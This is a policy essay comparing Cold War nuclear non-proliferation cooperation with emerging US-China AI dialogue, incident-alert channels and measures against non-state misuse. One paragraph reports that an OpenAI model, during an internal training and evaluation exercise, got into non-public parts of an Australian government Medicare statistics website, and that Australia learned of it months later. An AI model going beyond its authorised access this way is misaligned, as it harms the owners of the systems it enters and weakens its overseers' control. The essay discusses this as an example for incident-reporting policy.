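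Both superpowers kept competing in public. The Soviet press accused the United States and its allies of helping South Africa develop a bomb while Soviet officials were working with the Americans to stop it from getting one. At the United Nations that September, however, an American ambassador called Gromyko's remarks on the subject "careful and moderate".

The promise to Carter proved worthless. In October the South African prime minister, John Vorster, told an American television interviewer that he was not aware of having made it. South African officials later revealed that the test planned for August would have been a rehearsal without any nuclear material, because the enrichment plant had not yet produced enough uranium for a bomb. The pressure therefore stopped a rehearsal, and probably the real test that would have followed, but it did not stop the enrichment plant. South Africa completed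 its first bomb with a uranium core in 1979 and had six by the end of the 1980s, when it reopened one of the shafts.

Stopping the test was still useful, because an open test could have pushed other countries towards the bomb, and a secret arsenal was probably easier to give up than an announced one. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990 and is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all.

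### When one rival refused: China and Pakistan

The Americans had asked for Soviet help against a third country before, without success. In July 1963, while his envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to complete the test ban, President Kennedy cabled him to sound out Khrushchev on "means of limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development" and to find out whether the Soviet Union would act itself or accept American action.

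Khrushchev brushed the subject aside. He was receiving a Chinese delegation that month in a last attempt to patch up the quarrel between the two communist powers. Joining Washington against China would have confirmed Beijing's charge that he had betrayed the communist cause.

The Americans tried again in September 1964, when they expected China to test a bomb soon. McGeorge Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its bomb three weeks later.

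By 1969 the superpowers had swapped positions. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. On 18 August a Soviet embassy official, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. President Nixon had told his advisers days earlier that the United States could not let China be crushed. On 5 September his under secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that Washington would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a major war.

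The Soviet Union did not attack. Historians disagree about whether it had seriously considered attacking or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. China did begin negotiating that autumn. Washington had started to see China as a useful counterweight to Moscow, and Nixon visited Beijing less than three years later.

The war in Afghanistan got in the way of American pressure on Pakistan. The United States cut off most of its aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Eight months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route by which American weapons reached the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress let it waive the aid cutoff. From 1985 the law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Reagan and Bush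 did so until October 1990, when Bush declined, 20 months after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan could assemble a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

Moscow could do little about Pakistan on its own. It was fighting guerrillas who operated from Pakistani territory, so a Soviet warning would have looked like a threat from an enemy and given Pakistan another reason to want both American protection and a bomb.

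### Whether it matters that neither rival needs the target

These cases suggest that joint pressure works when neither rival needs the country under suspicion. The table also includes North Korea. In the mid-1980s, the United States was worried about a new reactor at Yongbyon and urged Moscow to bring its ally into the NPT.

| Target | Did Washington need it? | Did Moscow need it? | What the target had to do | Result |
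|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | No | Somewhat, to keep its claim to lead world communism | Abandon its programme | Moscow refused to help, and China tested |
| China, 1969 | Increasingly | No | Lose an arsenal it already had | Washington objected, and nothing happened |
| South Africa, 1977 | Somewhat, over Rhodesia and Namibia | No | Stop work at one site | It stopped, then built bombs in secret |
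| Pakistan, 1980s | Yes | No | Abandon its programme | Washington kept up its aid, and Pakistan got the bomb |
| North Korea, 1985 | No | Somewhat, as an ally | Sign the NPT | It signed, but later built bombs |

Pakistan provides the best evidence for the idea, because America's need for Pakistan's help changed while the nuclear programme continued. Washington punished Pakistan in 1979, stopped when the war in Afghanistan made Pakistan useful, and punished it again after the war. Washington was freer to apply pressure when it did not need Pakistan, but neither round of punishment ended the programme.

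The idea also leaves the meaning of "need" unclear. Washington wanted something from South Africa in 1977 but still put pressure on it. If the only evidence that a government could do without the target is that it applied pressure, the explanation is circular.

The size of the demand seems to matter at least as much. South Africa had to stop visible work at one place, and satellites could show whether it had. China would have had to give up a programme that its leaders considered essential, and nobody had the leverage to make them do so short of war. The demand on North Korea was also small at first, and Moscow promised to supply power reactors in return. North Korea then put off accepting inspections until 1992. In both successes, the target gave the superpowers what they could see or what they had asked for in writing, and carried on with the rest of its work.

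### Meetings every six months

American and Soviet officials could build on existing cooperation each time a suspect appeared. They had worked together on exports and at the IAEA since India's test in 1974, and Bidgood reports that they held high-level consultations on non-proliferation every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

The regular talks of the Reagan years began in December 1982, after George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Gromyko agreed to them that autumn. Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for nuclear affairs, led one delegation, and Andranik Petrosyants, head of the Soviet state committee for atomic energy, led the other. Both brought diplomats and arms control officials. They discussed safeguards, export rules and individual countries that worried them. They also prepared for the NPT's 1985 review conference, which, unlike the previous one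 in 1980, ended with an agreed declaration.

The non-proliferation meetings continued even though relations were very bad in those years. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and that November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in Europe.

Besides personal trust between negotiators, Potter and Bidgood credit agencies that worked mainly on non-proliferation, such as the American arms control agency (which closed in 1999). Both must have helped, but the subject of the meetings probably mattered more, since the missile talks also had experienced negotiators and the same agency's backing, and they broke down anyway. Nobody at the non-proliferation consultations had to give up a weapon, so neither government could punish the other much by staying away. The meetings also produced few formal agreements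 for opponents at home to attack. When Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they issued a joint statement in which they called the consultations "businesslike and constructive" and promised more of them.

### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China have had nothing as regular. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* plausibly attributes this to different aims. Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion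 of risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was one sentence long and included no means of verification, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The change of administration in Washington two months later ended both the Geneva channel and the State Department post held by one of the two officials who had led the American side.

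Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among promising fields for cooperation, but the presidents focused on a trade truce and did not set up talks on AI.

The United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this on 19 May and said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that by September the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject.

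Expectations for the new talks were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, as expecting the officials to agree on definitions of a few basic terms, such as "frontier model".

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that affected national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving them out may have made agreement possible, as it did when the superpowers left NATO's existing arrangements out of the NPT.

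Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, and CCTV News names Bessent and He as the leaders of the two sides. This arrangement gives the talks powerful sponsors but also ties them to tariffs. Bessent and He have many other issues to argue about, whereas Kennedy and Petrosyants dealt mainly with nuclear matters.

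The presidents approved the idea in Washington a few days later. The White House text, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), says they agreed to create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Both texts say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Apart from the name of the technology, they differ only slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

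*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term, which is a small reason to be cautious about agreed wording.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

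Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions further. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese account adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

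Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's accounts contain only Xi's general remark about human control, so it is unclear whether Beijing thinks it made this promise. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

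The November dialogue probably did not meet as planned. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a session or said that the incident channel was open, and neither government appears to have announced either one since. The presidents' conversation could count as an exchange of views, although it produced no public result on testing methods. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

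### What the incident channel covers

As Bessent describes the channel, each government would use it to report a serious incident involving its own models. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised in 1971 to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons, so that the other would not mistake the accident for an attack. A Kalahari-style warning, by contrast, is about somebody else's programme, and the government that sends it wants something done about it.

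The published texts neither include nor exclude third parties. "AI incidents" could cover incidents involving a model in any country. Another Chinese account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, says that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which would naturally include misuse by third parties. But no official on either side has publicly said that the channel is for reporting third parties.

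It could grow in that direction. In 1985 Washington and Moscow agreed that their 1971 agreement also required them to consult about nuclear incidents caused by terrorists or other unauthorised groups. This took 14 years, but they already had an agreement to extend.

The United States and China have also not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

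An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it may be to set the threshold for a warning. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Washington probably did not need to tell Beijing about the breach itself, since it happened in a third country's system and the damage seems to have been slight. But the same behaviour in a Chinese government system would have looked like espionage.

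Information Age reported in November that Australia's government did not hear of the breach until September. A hotline between capitals is of little use if the company that notices an incident says nothing for three months. Both governments would therefore need rules requiring their developers to report incidents quickly, and an office staffed at all hours by people who could understand the reports. The superpowers opened permanently staffed centres for notices about missiles in 1988, 25 years after installing the first hotline.

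Agreeing on what should follow an alert is harder. Under the 1971 agreement, the country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. A developer can similarly shut down a model on its own servers, but not if the weights are public. The other government will also wonder whether the alert is true. A state that had carried out a cyberattack could report it as an accident with a runaway model, and the victim might not be able to tell the difference. The recipient would therefore want records from the developer as well as a telephone call, but the developer would be reluctant to give them to a rival power.

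Lonergan suggests treating the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Such measures are not enforced or verified, and they do not limit what either country may build. By that standard, the channel could be useful even if the two countries never extended it to third parties.

The Kalahari warning went through an ordinary embassy, which suggests that the lack of a dedicated line is not the main obstacle to warnings about third parties. The two governments would need to agree on whom to worry about and have some way to put pressure on them. Few countries would qualify if the target had to be one that neither rival needs. France and South Korea are American allies, and both powers want good relations with the United Arab Emirates. Joint pressure looks more realistic against a company, or against a government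 that was merely slow to deal with a criminal group on its territory. One rival might have the information and the other the influence, as in 1977.

### Passing on a warning without the secret behind it

In 1977 the Soviet Union could tell the Americans where to look without revealing how it knew, because the Americans could check with their own satellites.

Some invented numbers show how much the checking matters. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain foreign laboratory is running a stolen model. Beijing would send a warning 60 per cent of the time if the laboratory had the model, and 10 per cent of the time if it did not, through error or to make trouble. Once a warning arrives, the chance that the laboratory has the model rises to

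(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24.

That is too low to justify much pressure on anyone. Now suppose Washington can check in a way that finds a real copy 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the check comes back positive, the chance rises from 24 to 85 per cent, and Beijing has not had to reveal anything about its source. But if the check finds only 60 per cent of real copies and gives false alarms 30 per cent of the time, a positive result raises the chance to just 39 per cent. (Both calculations assume that the warning and the check do not go wrong for the same reason.)

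AI is closer to the second case. A copied model sits on ordinary servers, where satellites cannot see it. To be believed, the government sending a warning might have to show more of its evidence, such as an intercepted message, and that could expose an informant or a hacked network. It would do better to name something the other side can inspect by itself. For a stolen model on a rented server, this could be the cloud company and the account, or a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone who finds a suspicious file can calculate its code and compare the two, but cannot reconstruct the original file from the fingerprint. A thief can defeat this check by changing the file slightly, so a fingerprint helps only against careless thieves.

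A warning can also give away the capability. If Washington told Beijing exactly how a third party got a model to design a virus, it would hand over the method. A useful notice could describe the kind of ability involved, roughly how serious it was and what defenders should do, without including the prompts or results. For a software flaw, the best warning may be the patch itself, though an expert can often work out the flaw from the patch.

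In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues assessed whether joint work in different areas would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They found two areas most suitable: methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling incidents.

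By their criteria, Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods needs some care. Rules for running a fair test, or for deciding when a developer should repeat one, reveal little. The test questions can be dangerous, because a set that measures how well a model can help make a pathogen also shows a developer what to train it on. Techniques for getting a model to perform its best on a test are also useful to anyone who wants a stronger model.

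The nuclear powers faced the same choice over the locks that stop people from arming a bomb without a code. In the early 1960s American officials deliberately described the idea in public, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that rivals can share a simple safety device this way, but that complicated ones require engineers to work together closely, which exposes more about the weapons. In AI, an agreed form for reporting incidents is simple, but sharing a system for monitoring agents inside a company's network would reveal a good deal about the network.

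Chinese experts have mostly proposed the simpler kind of exchange. One scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests work on terminology, safety evaluation and incident communication. The scholar also suggests joint or parallel exercises based on imaginary scenarios. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

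A parallel exercise would be an easy place to start. American and Chinese officials could each work through the same invented incident, perhaps one in which a model from a third country starts breaking into banks in both Shanghai and New York. They could then compare whom they would have told, how soon, and what they would have left out. They would have to decide who answers the telephone and what counts as a serious incident, but neither side would need to disclose anything about a real model.

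## Extending cooperation to terrorists and other non-state groups

South Africa stopped preparing its nuclear test in 1977 because other governments could threaten its power station, its trade and its standing abroad. A terrorist group has few such things to lose. The superpowers' best hope of keeping a bomb from terrorists was to stop them from stealing or buying fissile material, most of which the superpowers owned.

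### Why treaties and threats do not stop a thief

The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, including terrorists, but it does much less to prevent theft. Only states can join the treaty, and IAEA inspectors look for signs that a government has diverted its own material, while the government remains responsible for guarding it. The treaty also does not require inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, which have nearly all the world's weapons-grade material.

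Deterrence is also weak against terrorist groups. A government considering a nuclear attack has to expect the victim to identify it and retaliate. A terrorist group may have no territory to strike, its members may expect to die anyway, and nobody may be able to prove who carried out the attack. Threats can still work on people the group depends on, such as officials who might sell it uranium or smugglers who want to survive. A group may also drop a plan that it expects to fail, so good security around nuclear material deters some thefts as well as stopping others.

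Bunn, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2013) argue in *Steps to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism*, a joint American and Russian study, that nuclear material should be protected where it is, because the amount needed for a bomb is small and very hard to find once it is missing. They think a technically skilled group could build a crude bomb. Electronic locks would probably stop such a group from setting off a stolen warhead, but the group could cut the warhead open and use the material inside. Al-Qaeda tried for almost two decades to buy material and recruit experts, and militants from the North Caucasus scouted Russian warhead stores. Al-Qaeda seemed to have failed, though Bunn and colleagues could not rule out that it had acquired some material.

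### What the superpowers agreed before 1991

The superpowers' joint draft on radiological weapons was mainly about states. Potter and Bidgood, in War on the Rocks, trace it to a Soviet resolution against all new weapons of mass destruction, which American officials feared would cover "virtually anything (including the jaw-bone of an ass)". The United States proposed a narrower ban instead. The text that the two governments presented in Geneva in July 1979 would have committed states not to develop, make, stockpile or use devices designed to cause harm by scattering radioactive material. It exempted nuclear weapons, which also scatter such material.

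The two delegations had kept working on the draft despite a dispute over American plans to deploy the neutron bomb. They then defended it together against governments that wanted it to cover more, such as attacks on nuclear power stations. The draft never became a treaty and dropped off the agenda in the 1990s. It would probably have done little about terrorists, who could more easily steal a radioactive source from a hospital than a weapon from an army.

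The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dealt with theft directly. It opened for signature on 3 March 1980, according to the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980), and both superpowers signed it that year despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), requires governments to guard civil nuclear material while it travels between countries and forbids them to export any without assurances that it will be protected on the way. For the most dangerous shipments, including any with 2 kg or more of plutonium, escorts must watch the cargo constantly and stay in contact with response forces. The original convention let each government decide how to guard the same material at home. A 2005 amendment required governments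 to protect it there too, but did not enter into force until 2016.

The convention's criminal rules applied to domestic nuclear material from the start. Every party must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, to obtain it by fraud or force, or to threaten to kill people with it. A country that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". After a theft, governments must quickly warn the countries that seem to be affected, help recover the material if asked, and ensure that it is returned, but none has to share information that would endanger its security. The convention mentions military stocks, by far the largest, only in its preamble.

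The third step widened the superpowers' 1971 promise to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Article 2 of the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) applies this promise to any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a nuclear war. Under Article 5, each side should respond to other unexplained nuclear incidents in a way that its rival is unlikely to misread, but may choose whether to share information.

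It was unclear how far these duties applied to a bomb that belonged to neither government. In 1983, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed that the two sides keep in close contact during any incident of nuclear terrorism. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the senators wanted these exchanges to be voluntary. The common understanding of June 1985 went further and confirmed that the duty to notify and consult covered incidents involving terrorists and other unauthorised groups. This could help keep a terrorist explosion in Moscow from starting a war with the United States, but it did nothing to prevent the theft that would make such an explosion possible.

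### Locking up the Soviet arsenal

Theft became the main worry when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem in the Clinton White House, describes what followed in a chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021). Soviet nuclear security had relied on closed borders, privileged workers and the KGB, and was designed mainly to keep out American spies. After the collapse, workers sometimes went unpaid for months, some fences had gaping holes, and many buildings had no detector to catch someone carrying out bomb material in a briefcase.

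In 1992 a worker at the Luch plant near Moscow stole 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little at a time over several months, without anyone noticing. In 1994 several kilograms of highly enriched uranium turned up in a parked car in Prague, and some plutonium reached Munich on a flight from Moscow.

In November 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Nunn–Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By 2003 the United States had provided $6.4 billion for this and related programmes across the former Soviet Union, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The table's account of the main nuclear work, nearly all of it in Russia, draws on *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2013).

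| Work | Budget years | American money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying Russian missiles, submarines and bombers | 1993–2013 | $1.77 billion | Dismantling equipment and expertise |
| Moving warheads | 1992–2011 | $409 million | Safer rail cars, containers and emergency vehicles |
| Guarding warhead stores (Pentagon) | 1995–2011 | About $840 million | Fences, alarms and computerised stock lists |
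| Guarding naval and rocket-force sites (Energy Department) | 2002–2012 | $1.04 billion | Upgrades at 39 naval warhead sites, 11 naval fuel sites and 25 rocket-force sites |
| Guarding other plutonium and enriched uranium | 2002–2012 | $1.21 billion | Upgrades at weapons plants and civilian institutes |
| Storing material from dismantled warheads | 1992–2001 | $484 million | A fortified store at Mayak and over 26,000 containers |

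The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) counts 7,616 warheads deactivated by the end of May 2013, out of about 13,300 in the mid-1990s. It also lists 926 destroyed long-range missiles, 616 trainloads of warheads and security improvements at 24 warhead stores. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the Soviet warheads on their territory, and Nikitin and Woolf report that promises of American help contributed to that decision.

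Most of these figures are better evidence of disarmament than of theft prevention, because prevented thefts can't be counted the way destroyed missiles can. Even the number of secured buildings could mislead. GAO found in 2007 that the Energy Department called a building "secured" after only limited improvements, and that Russia had kept Americans out of two sites with vast amounts of material. By the auditors' later figures, Russia holds at least 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A bomb could require only 25 kg of the weapons-grade kind, equal to about 0.004 per cent of that stock.

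### Proving the work without showing the secrets

The US government wanted proof that Russia had installed the equipment American taxpayers had bought, but the Russian government did not want Americans walking around its weapons plants. Scientists from the two countries' nuclear laboratories, who had begun working together on their own projects, found a compromise in the mid-1990s. At the most sensitive sites, Russian staff would install the equipment and provide photographs and records of its use as proof.

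This arrangement let them start improving security at Russia's warhead assembly and dismantlement plants, which no American could enter. In 1997 new managers at the Energy Department decided not to pay for anything their own people could not see. The security work at the plants stopped and never resumed. The decision protected the budget from possible misuse but left some of Russia's most dangerous material less secure.

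Trust between individuals sometimes helped people get around the problem. In September 1998 Byron Gardner, who led the American team working with the Russian navy, met Admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar and suggested that they start protecting naval warheads as well as reactor fuel. Gardner had no authority to offer this. Yurasov thought the subject too sensitive for telephone or email, so they agreed that Gardner would receive a message saying only "da" or "nyet". The answer was "da", and other branches of the Russian forces later asked for similar help.

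The Pentagon also found a way to check sites that its auditors could not visit. It kept a camera in a jointly sealed box some distance from the site. When an audit was due, a Russian officer took the camera to the site and photographed the fences and alarms. Sometimes the photographs had to include an unusual object that the Americans had supplied that day, to show that the pictures were new.

Securing plutonium in Kazakhstan depended more on Russia's knowledge than on access. Soviet experiments had left the plutonium in tunnels at a former nuclear test site, where scavengers were digging for scrap metal. Only Russian scientists knew exactly what was there, and some of the material could reveal the design of Russian weapons. In the mid-2000s, several years into the work, they disclosed about 100 kg more, in even more sensitive forms. Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States finished sealing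 or removing the material in 2012.

Fear of terrorism sped up the work inside Russia. After the September 2001 attacks in the United States and the 2004 Beslan school siege, American officials showed the Russian defence minister satellite pictures of weak points at Russian warhead storage sites. In February 2005, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed at Bratislava to finish a list of security improvements by the end of 2008, and they largely did.

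### Making every government responsible

The United States could pay for fences in Russia, but not everywhere. In April 2004, a few months after the Khan network was exposed, both countries joined a unanimous Security Council vote for Resolution 1540, which made each government responsible for the people and companies on its own territory. The resolution also binds countries that never joined the NPT.

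UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws forbidding them to make, acquire, move or use such weapons. Each state must also account for dangerous materials, guard them, and control its borders and exports. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures but does not define them. A committee collects reports from governments and can arrange help, but it cannot punish anyone. A government could appear compliant for years by passing a good law without hiring inspectors to enforce it.

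In July 2006 Bush and Putin also launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia chaired together. It was voluntary, and 89 countries eventually joined. Members endorsed a set of principles, practised detecting smuggled material and rehearsed their response to an attack. Matthew Bunn considers it a missed opportunity because it paid little attention to guarding material against theft, the work in which the two countries had most experience.

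### How the cooperation ended

Most American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security had stopped by the end of 2014. In September 2013, Bunn and colleagues had written that it had "continued uninterrupted for more than two decades", even after the 2008 war in Georgia. They took this as a sign of how closely the two countries' vital interests matched.

By 2012, Russia could pay for its own guards and resented the Nunn–Lugar program, under which Americans inspected Russian sites but Russians had less say and less access in return. That year the Russian government said it did not want to renew the agreement behind the program, which expired in June 2013. A narrower agreement replaced it, but Russia signed few new contracts.

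After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, each country ended cooperation that the other valued. The United States stopped joint work on nuclear energy as part of its sanctions, and in December Russia ended nearly all joint work on nuclear security. Since the 2015 budget, Congress has largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear agency from paying for new work in Russia. Some cooperation survived, including the return to Russia of enriched uranium from Soviet-supplied reactors in other countries.

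More of this cooperation ended later. In October 2016 Russia suspended an agreement under which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and in 2025 it withdrew. The Global Initiative stopped meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The committee for Resolution 1540 carried on, and that November the Security Council renewed its mandate for ten years, which did not require Americans and Russians to work together at each other's sites.

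The danger was as real in December 2014 as the year before, so a shared danger did not protect the cooperation from the rivalry. Potter and Bidgood think it largely did during the Cold War, but accept that it no longer does. The talks that survived the crises of 1983 had required much less of either side. Nunn–Lugar required one government to pay and the other to let foreigners into its most secret buildings, so both had critics at home waiting for an excuse to end it.

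Cooperation also declined partly because it had succeeded. By 2013 the most urgent repairs were complete, and a Moscow research institute that had long supported the joint work declared that the work had achieved its objectives. Russia still had its own reasons to keep terrorists away from its uranium. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reports that outside experts thought Russian sites had probably maintained their defences against intruders but were unlikely to have adequate protection against theft by their own staff. US officials could not be certain, because Americans could no longer visit the sites.

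### Four views on AI and non-state actors

According to Brookings, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that the US and Chinese governments would agree on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The incident channel they approved in September does not mention nonstate actors. Four participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have considered how the two governments might cooperate against such groups.

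Chan, whose essay the other three respond to, worries most about biology. To attack with an engineered virus, terrorists would have to design, produce and spread it, and he thinks AI could help them with each step. He proposes that the United States and China agree on what their companies' models should refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological work. Otherwise, a group refused help by a model from one country could turn to a less strict developer in the other, which he calls "safety arbitrage".

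He also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse models, including sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible identities. This would help if one group spread its questions across American and Chinese services. It would be his hardest idea to carry out, because Washington would not want to give Beijing the names of users whom China might regard as dissidents. Descriptions of methods would be safer to exchange than names.

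Finally, he recommends emergency channels, formal and informal, for a crisis that may involve a non-state group. His example is an attack on one country that somebody has disguised to look as if it came from the other. The 1985 understanding served much the same purpose for crises involving a terrorist's nuclear bomb.

O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, supports these ideas but doubts that governments could verify much. Computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive buildings for a satellite to find, and decades of effort have produced no inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees some promise in checking who orders synthetic DNA and in what he calls "societal verification" of leading scientists' activities. He fears that none of this will be enough while the major powers are preparing to use the same technologies against each other. He ends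 by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence acceptable to both.

A settlement over Taiwan would help, but the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons without first settling any comparable dispute. Verification also matters less here than in an agreement to disarm. Russia wanted its warhead plants to be secure whether or not Americans could check them, and Washington's insistence on checking left the plants less secure than they could have been. The same reasoning applies to an AI company's defences against thieves, but less strongly to rules that would lose the company customers.

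Qi wants cooperation to be specific, gradual and compatible with development. He suggests starting with similar rules for refusing chemical and biological questions, limited exchanges between regulators and joint discussion of hypothetical cases. He argues that the danger depends on more than a model's abilities, since a tool for designing organisms is much more dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders easily. He therefore wants scientists, companies and international bodies involved, as they are in monitoring epidemics.

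Zheng argues that the two countries must cooperate but that this will not be enough. In his view, the nuclear system kept weapons from terrorists through tight control of materials, national laws that made governments answerable for their own companies, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He thinks tight control of materials cannot work for AI, because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, and a malicious group can always look for the least regulated country.

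He therefore wants the United States and China to agree to forbid a few uses of AI, then take those bans to regional bodies and the United Nations. Both are permanent members of the Security Council and could propose an AI version of Resolution 1540. They would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The essays do not explain why those governments would agree. But the precedent is encouraging, since Resolution 1540 binds even India and Pakistan, which reject the NPT.

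### What carries over from uranium to software

The convention's rule on returning stolen material would achieve little for AI, because a thief could return a model's weights and keep a copy. Nunn–Lugar could reduce the danger by moving uranium to fewer buildings. A company can likewise keep its weights on fewer machines, but this helps only until the first copy leaks.

The criminal rules would carry over better. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so a hacker who stole a model from one country could be fairly safe in the other. If both countries made such theft a crime and promised to prosecute any suspect they would not extradite, neither would have to hand over its own citizens. Each government would probably still protect hackers who had been working for it.

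Both governments can also require their own developers to adopt safeguards, as Resolution 1540 requires every state with dangerous materials to do. They could make companies protect their model weights from thieves, test each new model for dangerous abilities, watch for malicious users and report thefts. Each government would enforce the rules through its own inspectors and courts. The arrangement could survive a political quarrel better than Nunn–Lugar did, because neither country would need the other's money or permission to continue.

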